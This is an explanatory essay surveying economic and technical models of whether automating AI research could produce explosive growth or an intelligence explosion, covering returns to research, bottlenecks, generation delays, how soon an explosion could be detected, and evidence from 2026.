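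Their model nevertheless gives a useful rule for the future. If x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and capital's share of income is stable, automation adds about

x / (1 − σ)

to the yearly growth of output per person. The past rate of 1.7% adds 2.4 percentage points when σ is 0.3. Growth of 30% a year would require x to be about 21%, so that the work left to people halved every three to four years. The fifth of tasks that people still did in 2023 would have to shrink to about 2.4% within a decade.

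Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation speeds up research, and research speeds up automation.

- **AI continues the pattern of private business.** Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.
- **The whole economy automates like the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and makes income infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

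The results are preliminary. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti had put the 13% at 19%.

The modest future is also less stable than it looks. Its long-run growth rate depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

long-run growth = population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

In the private-business version, Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, so growth approaches 19% a year, but this takes far longer than a century. If Φ were 0.90, growth would approach 9%, and if Φ were 1 or above, growth would explode. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell whether it is below 1. The simulation is therefore better evidence that weak links delay an acceleration than that they prevent one.

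If 5% of tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks are running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia at night. People might keep teaching kindergarten and caring for patients because parents and patients want a person, but it is hard to see why no machine could ever rewire a building.

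The reply to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks limit growth only while they last. As other things become cheap, the remaining human tasks take up a growing share of total spending, so automating them becomes more profitable. Besiroglu adds that removing a bottleneck releases all at once the gains it had held back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough. This answers the claim that bottlenecks make explosive growth impossible. But the incentive to automate expensive work has existed for a century, as Clancy points out, and the pace of automation in private business has slowed slightly since 2000.

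Charles Jones also co-authored a newer model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which covers only the years to 2030. It sets σ at 0.5 and has AI take over cognitive work at three speeds, without assigning probabilities to them.

| Scenario | American GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

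In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, even though no physical work is automated. Weak links are therefore compatible with growth several times faster than any rich country has sustained. Faster research contributes less than 1% to productivity in every scenario, because research still needs physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and cannot produce a singularity.

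### Adding computing power and data

In Korinek and colleagues' model, the user chooses how fast AI advances. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes that pace depend on investment, in a loop with three parts:

1. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Effective compute used to train AI determines which share of tasks it can do. Effective compute used to run AI determines how many digital workers there are for each of those tasks.
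3. Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, and part of it pays for more chips and research.

The main result is that this loop can accelerate growth, though how much depends on the inputs. Epoch AI regards several as crucial: how well AI work can replace human work, how much research spending improves hardware and software, how quickly firms can build new capacity, how efficient hardware can become, and how much computing full automation would take. The last is especially hard to estimate because nobody has yet automated all work.

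The model includes limits that simpler ones omit, such as energy supply and the heat that computers produce. It assumes that a single well-informed planner sets investment to maximize people's consumption over time. This probably makes investment larger and better timed than it would really be, and so makes growth too high. Optional settings add uncertainty about AI and let the planner undervalue research. But the model leaves out all technical progress outside AI, which makes growth too low. It is more useful for comparing assumptions than for forecasting a date.

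*GATE* also leaves out the supply of training data. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, production generates the data that automation needs, and the outcome depends on whether the stock of machines can grow. If that stock is fixed, the share of tasks left to people falls only as a power of time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time and first halves in ten years, the next halving takes 20 years and the one after that 40. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but at a higher cost than people.

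If people reinvest output in more machines, the model reaches its finite-time singularity even if each extra batch of data helps much less than the last and machines wear out quickly. This is partly because the model assumes that data never lose value. That assumption is generous, since records of how people worked ten years ago may be of little use in a changed economy. The fixed-capital result, by contrast, shows that people could keep doing the last human tasks for a long time even if machines were able to do them.

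### Regulation, slow experiments and physical work

Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would lead to explosive growth, which they defined as growth of at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least ten years. Clancy put the probability at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. They disagreed more about how quickly AI would get past obstacles outside the growth equations than about the equations themselves.

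One of Clancy's worries was regulation, since new drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Besiroglu replied that the cost of training an AI system of a given capability was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later, so governments would need extraordinary surveillance to stop people from obtaining it. He also expected the enormous potential profits to create pressure to change the rules.

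This is a good argument against relying on bans on AI itself, but it is weaker against the rules Clancy listed, because an inspector can stop an unlicensed building or drug however cheap the AI that designed it. Besiroglu conceded that regulation might keep growth near its historical rate.

Clancy also argued that research takes time as well as thought, because crops have to grow, diseases have to progress, and engineers learn from rockets that blow up. Besiroglu answered that researchers with a thousand times as much brainpower could run many experiments at once, design them better, and replace some with simulations. They could launch dozens of rocket designs together instead of launching one, waiting a year, and launching an improved version.

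That would work well where the main obstacle is money. It would help less where each experiment depends on the result of the last, or where the outcome takes years to appear, as in a trial of whether a treatment prevents dementia. Researchers could replace such trials with simulations only if they already understood the disease well enough to trust the results. Clancy fairly called these hopes speculative, but his assumption that most delays would remain was speculative too.

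Physical work was another obstacle, because most jobs involve some of it and capable robots might take longer to develop than capable software. Where nobody has recorded how a job is done, robots might also have to learn it at the speed of a human apprentice. Besiroglu expected manufacturing and construction to become relatively expensive once cognitive work was cheap, which would draw investment and AI research towards robots. But high prices don't guarantee quick results. Energy has been worth trillions of dollars a year for decades, and fusion power stations are still not part of the grid.

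Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", different in each industry, to slow growth together, though he did not think any one of these obstacles would be enough. In industries without bottlenecks, prices would collapse and the industries would shrink as a share of the economy. Besiroglu thought past automation was a poor guide because each machine replaced a small part of one job and forced firms to reorganize around it, whereas a general AI worker could fill many existing jobs as they are. By the end of the debate, he considered any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% reasonable if such AI is developed.

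## Models of AI that speeds up its own research

Most of the obstacles on Clancy's list, such as building permits and slow-growing crops, lie outside AI laboratories. AI research mainly requires code, ideas and computing power, so machines may be able to do it long before they can do most other jobs. Several models therefore leave out most of the economy and describe AI that improves AI.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

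I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, which Toby Ord of Oxford University quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, comes down to four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People designed this machine, so a better designer could produce a better machine.
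4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, until human intelligence "would be left far behind".

The first three steps are hard to dispute once such a machine exists. The fourth needs a premise about the size of the gains. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but intelligence levels off only about 21% above that of the first machine. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats how much further intelligence each gain produces as the key issue.

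In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each 10% gain leads to another, intelligence increases by a factor of about 117 over fifty generations of systems. The premise doesn't specify the length of a generation, so it supports a prediction of very high intelligence better than one of a sudden jump.

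Another philosopher, David Thorstad, replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He doubts the claim because good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical resources are limited. He also points to exponential growth in computing power, which has brought only roughly linear gains on measures such as chess ratings.

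The chess example is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Ord points out that a linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence. Physical limits would end an explosion, but perhaps only after enormous gains. Whether harder ideas and slow steps would prevent one depends on how hard and how slow they are, which an equation can help clarify.

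### When AI supplies the researchers

The usual models avoid measuring intelligence. They use software efficiency, A, which doubles when a given level of AI ability takes half as much computing power. With E for research labour, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = E^λ A^(1−β)

Here λ says how strongly progress responds to labour, and β says how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and with a constant c,

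dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

This is the familiar hyperbola, with a scale effect B of λ − β. B is above zero exactly when the returns to research,

r = λ/β,

are above one. In words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above one, each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI labour for the next round.

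The best-known calculation comes from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and 20 others. Its central values, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, also use, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That gives an r of about 1.39 and a B of 0.39. If efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, its growth rate is ln(2)/4.5, or 15.4% a month, and the time to the singularity is

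T = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 17 months

The next table varies r while keeping β at 1.01 and the starting growth rate at 15.4% a month.

| r | Efficiency after one year (start = 1) | After two years | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 23 | never |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 40 | never |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 100 | after 64 months |
| 1.2 | 10 | 900 | after 32 months |
| 1.39 | 26 | past the singularity | after 17 months |

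If r = 0.9, the growth rate of efficiency halves over 64 months, while if r = 1.1, efficiency becomes infinite in that time. After one year, however, efficiency in the two cases differs by only about 40%. In the short run, the initial growth rate matters much more than whether r is just above or just below one.

The paper's own figure of 17 months is the time taken by nine doublings, not the time to reach infinity. The first doubling lasts 4.5 months, and each later one lasts 0.76 times as long as the one before. After the ninth, progress is a little over ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the doublings kept shortening in this way, the model would reach infinity at 19 months.

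The dates also depend on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to 23.

### Estimating the returns

Like q in the economy-wide models, r is a ratio of two growth rates, in this case the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year for models near the frontier. If research effort triples each year, threefold progress gives an r of 1 and tenfold progress gives an r of 2.1.

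According to Dong Jing (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the GovAI paper uses historical data from three areas of AI research, and its central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. One estimate has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, so it is compatible with either a loop that fades or one that explodes.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain why the data are so poor. Researchers can be counted by the number of papers on language processing, but this misses ideas from other parts of AI. Ho and Whitfill instead use figures for AI laboratories, where efficiency grew about threefold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research input, r is about 0.96.

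All these estimates come from research that people did. They would be wrong for automated research if AI made different kinds of discoveries, or if the easy improvements ran out faster than they have so far.

### Scarce chips and partial automation

Automation adds researchers but not the chips they need to run experiments. In an example from Ho and Whitfill, computing power has an exponent of two-thirds in research effort and labour has one-third, so doubling the number of AI researchers with the chips held fixed raises effort by only 26%. The effective returns fall to a third of their former value, which would reduce an r of 1.39 to 0.46, too low for an explosion.

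Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, both inputs would grow with efficiency, and r would return to 1.39.

That works only if small experiments are good guides to large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements pay off mainly at large scale, and they illustrate an extreme case with the formula

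capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 10, capability rises until A reaches 10 and then stays at 100, however good the algorithms become. The true relation is surely less extreme. But if it leans in this direction, an r estimated while training runs were growing fast is too high for a world in which they have stopped growing.

Researchers do not yet know how easily AI labour can replace experiments. They have tried to infer this from how laboratories respond to the relative prices of staff and chips, but have found no clear result.

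Partial automation of AI research is limited by the parts AI can't improve, as it is in the wider economy. If AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Growth could therefore speed up in a way that looks like the start of an explosion, then stall.

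An efficiency explosion also might not make AI good at everything. A laboratory could run a million times as many copies of a system that still lacks some important skill. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress may be slower where it can't. But these models leave out research that makes AI more intelligent as well as more efficient, so they could underestimate the gains.

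### The time it takes to train a successor

In the equation, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to train and deploy a better system before that system can speed up research, and Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. Because improvement happens in rounds, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The quickest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of gains soon.

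Ord considers it quite plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people and generation times fall, then settle into a much faster exponential once they can fall no further, and finally level off near some limit.

Li and colleagues add a fixed delay of D months to the equation. Research labour depends on the efficiency of systems from D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current efficiency. Any delay above zero removes the singularity, whatever the value of r, just as steps of fixed length do.

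Any delay rules out the infinity, but efficiency can still grow very quickly. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months. A laboratory that had doubled efficiency ten times would reach 20 doublings about six months later and 40 about six months after that, though some other limit would matter more long before then. A delay of a year would stretch the 6.4 months to about 25.

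### Help from the rest of the economy

Holding the number of chips fixed makes sense over a few months but not over several years, because better AI brings in money to buy more chips and can also help design them. Davidson and colleagues combine these loops. In their model, growth explodes if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns, which can happen even if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

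The 5% is a modest assumption, and six years is much slower than 17 months. The most demanding assumption is that software research is fully automated. The economic loop also runs through factories and power stations, which have their own generation times. But the loop can start well before AI measurably affects GDP, because a single company can already spend its growing revenue on chips.

Companies may also assign some of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share only delays the explosion. Diverting half would extend the 17 months to about 44. The singularity would become ordinary exponential growth only if the diverted share kept rising, reaching 47% once efficiency is ten times its starting level and 85% once it is a thousand times that level. Diverting researchers slows AI progress in the model but doesn't guarantee that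 safety research keeps up.

### A date that depends on luck

In real research, discoveries come at uneven intervals. Li and colleagues (October 2026) model progress as a series of separate ideas instead of a smooth process. Each idea multiplies efficiency by 1 + h, and the next one arrives after a random wait whose average length is proportional to A^(−B).

Randomness in when ideas arrive doesn't change the threshold at r = 1. If r is above one, the average wait shrinks by a constant factor from one idea to the next, so infinitely many waits add up to a finite time. If r is one or less, the average wait never shrinks, and the total is infinite. When the total is finite, randomness makes the date of the singularity uncertain.

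| Size of each idea | Mean time to singularity (months) | Middle 90% of outcomes (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Random variation matters more when progress comes from a few large ideas, because it averages out over many small ones. The spread also stays the same relative to the time remaining, because each new idea leaves the process in the same situation on a shorter timescale. If ideas come in doublings, a government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The central case begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so starting then would already be too late for a 95% chance.

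Uncertainty about r matters even more than luck. To illustrate this, Li and colleagues use a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and gives a 74% chance that r is above one. In those cases the median wait is again about 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the wait can be almost any length when r is barely above one.

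### How soon could an observer tell?

Early in an explosion, progress looks much like steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues work out how many ideas an observer must see to tell the two apart, if the observer decides only once and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. Under acceleration, each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

ℓ = B ln(1 + h)

The evidence in each waiting time grows with the square of the accumulated change, so after n ideas the total is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³. Holding the total at the level needed for a reliable decision makes n proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). The full approximation is

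n ≈ (12 z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error. For improvements of 10% and a B of 0.39, ℓ is 0.037, and

n ≈ 3.19 × 8.98 ≈ 29

The observer needs exactly 30 improvements of 10%, which would raise efficiency to 17 times its starting level. These would take 11.4 months on average and leave 5.6 months before the singularity. If each idea instead doubles efficiency, the observer needs nine ideas and then has less than two months left. With r at 1.1, the observer needs about 70 improvements of 10%, or an 870-fold gain in efficiency.

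These numbers are too optimistic for any real observer, because the test assumes that the observer knows the starting rate and the exact acceleration to look for, and sees every idea arrive. Not knowing the starting rate would probably raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%. Outsiders see only model releases and the figures that companies choose to publish, so direct information about how laboratories do their research may be more useful than watching the trend.

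### The evidence of late 2026

AI is quickly taking on more of the work of AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. At OpenAI, coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July figure from OpenAI showing that the share of research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

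These figures need not mean an equally large effect on progress. If people still do the other 74% of the work at their old pace, instant help with 26% speeds up the whole by at most 35%. If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, OpenAI's research labour would have roughly quadrupled, but with labour's exponent at one-third and the chips held fixed, research effort would be up by only about 60%. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

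Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains an acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by at least about 15%.

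They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its staff reported that a related model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate such gains and engineers' speed is only one part of research.

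This is the most useful attempt so far to test the models against data, but it doesn't settle much. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7%. The average also obscures any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

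Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 pilot study by METR, a group that tests AI models. Experts in the study gave a median chance of 20% that computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. People with a record of accurate forecasts gave it 8%. By September 2026, according to GovAI, some experts thought AI could take over all AI research within a few years.

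Even a threefold speed-up would not by itself show an explosion, because a laboratory can work several times faster without each gain bringing the next one sooner. In the "AI 2027" forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI research keeps accelerating. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that this forecast assumes very strong coding agents will mature into research agents with a better grasp of experiments. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, which makes the assumption more plausible, though an agent's choice of experiments is still harder to test than its code.

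In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance of AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. He did not expect a model to train its successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought it could happen within a year or two, probably first with a model behind the frontier. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided over whether automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

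Better data could narrow these disagreements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks, the main data so far, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing their progress. If teams with few chips and many AI researchers kept up with the others, the strongest objection to a software explosion would be much weaker.
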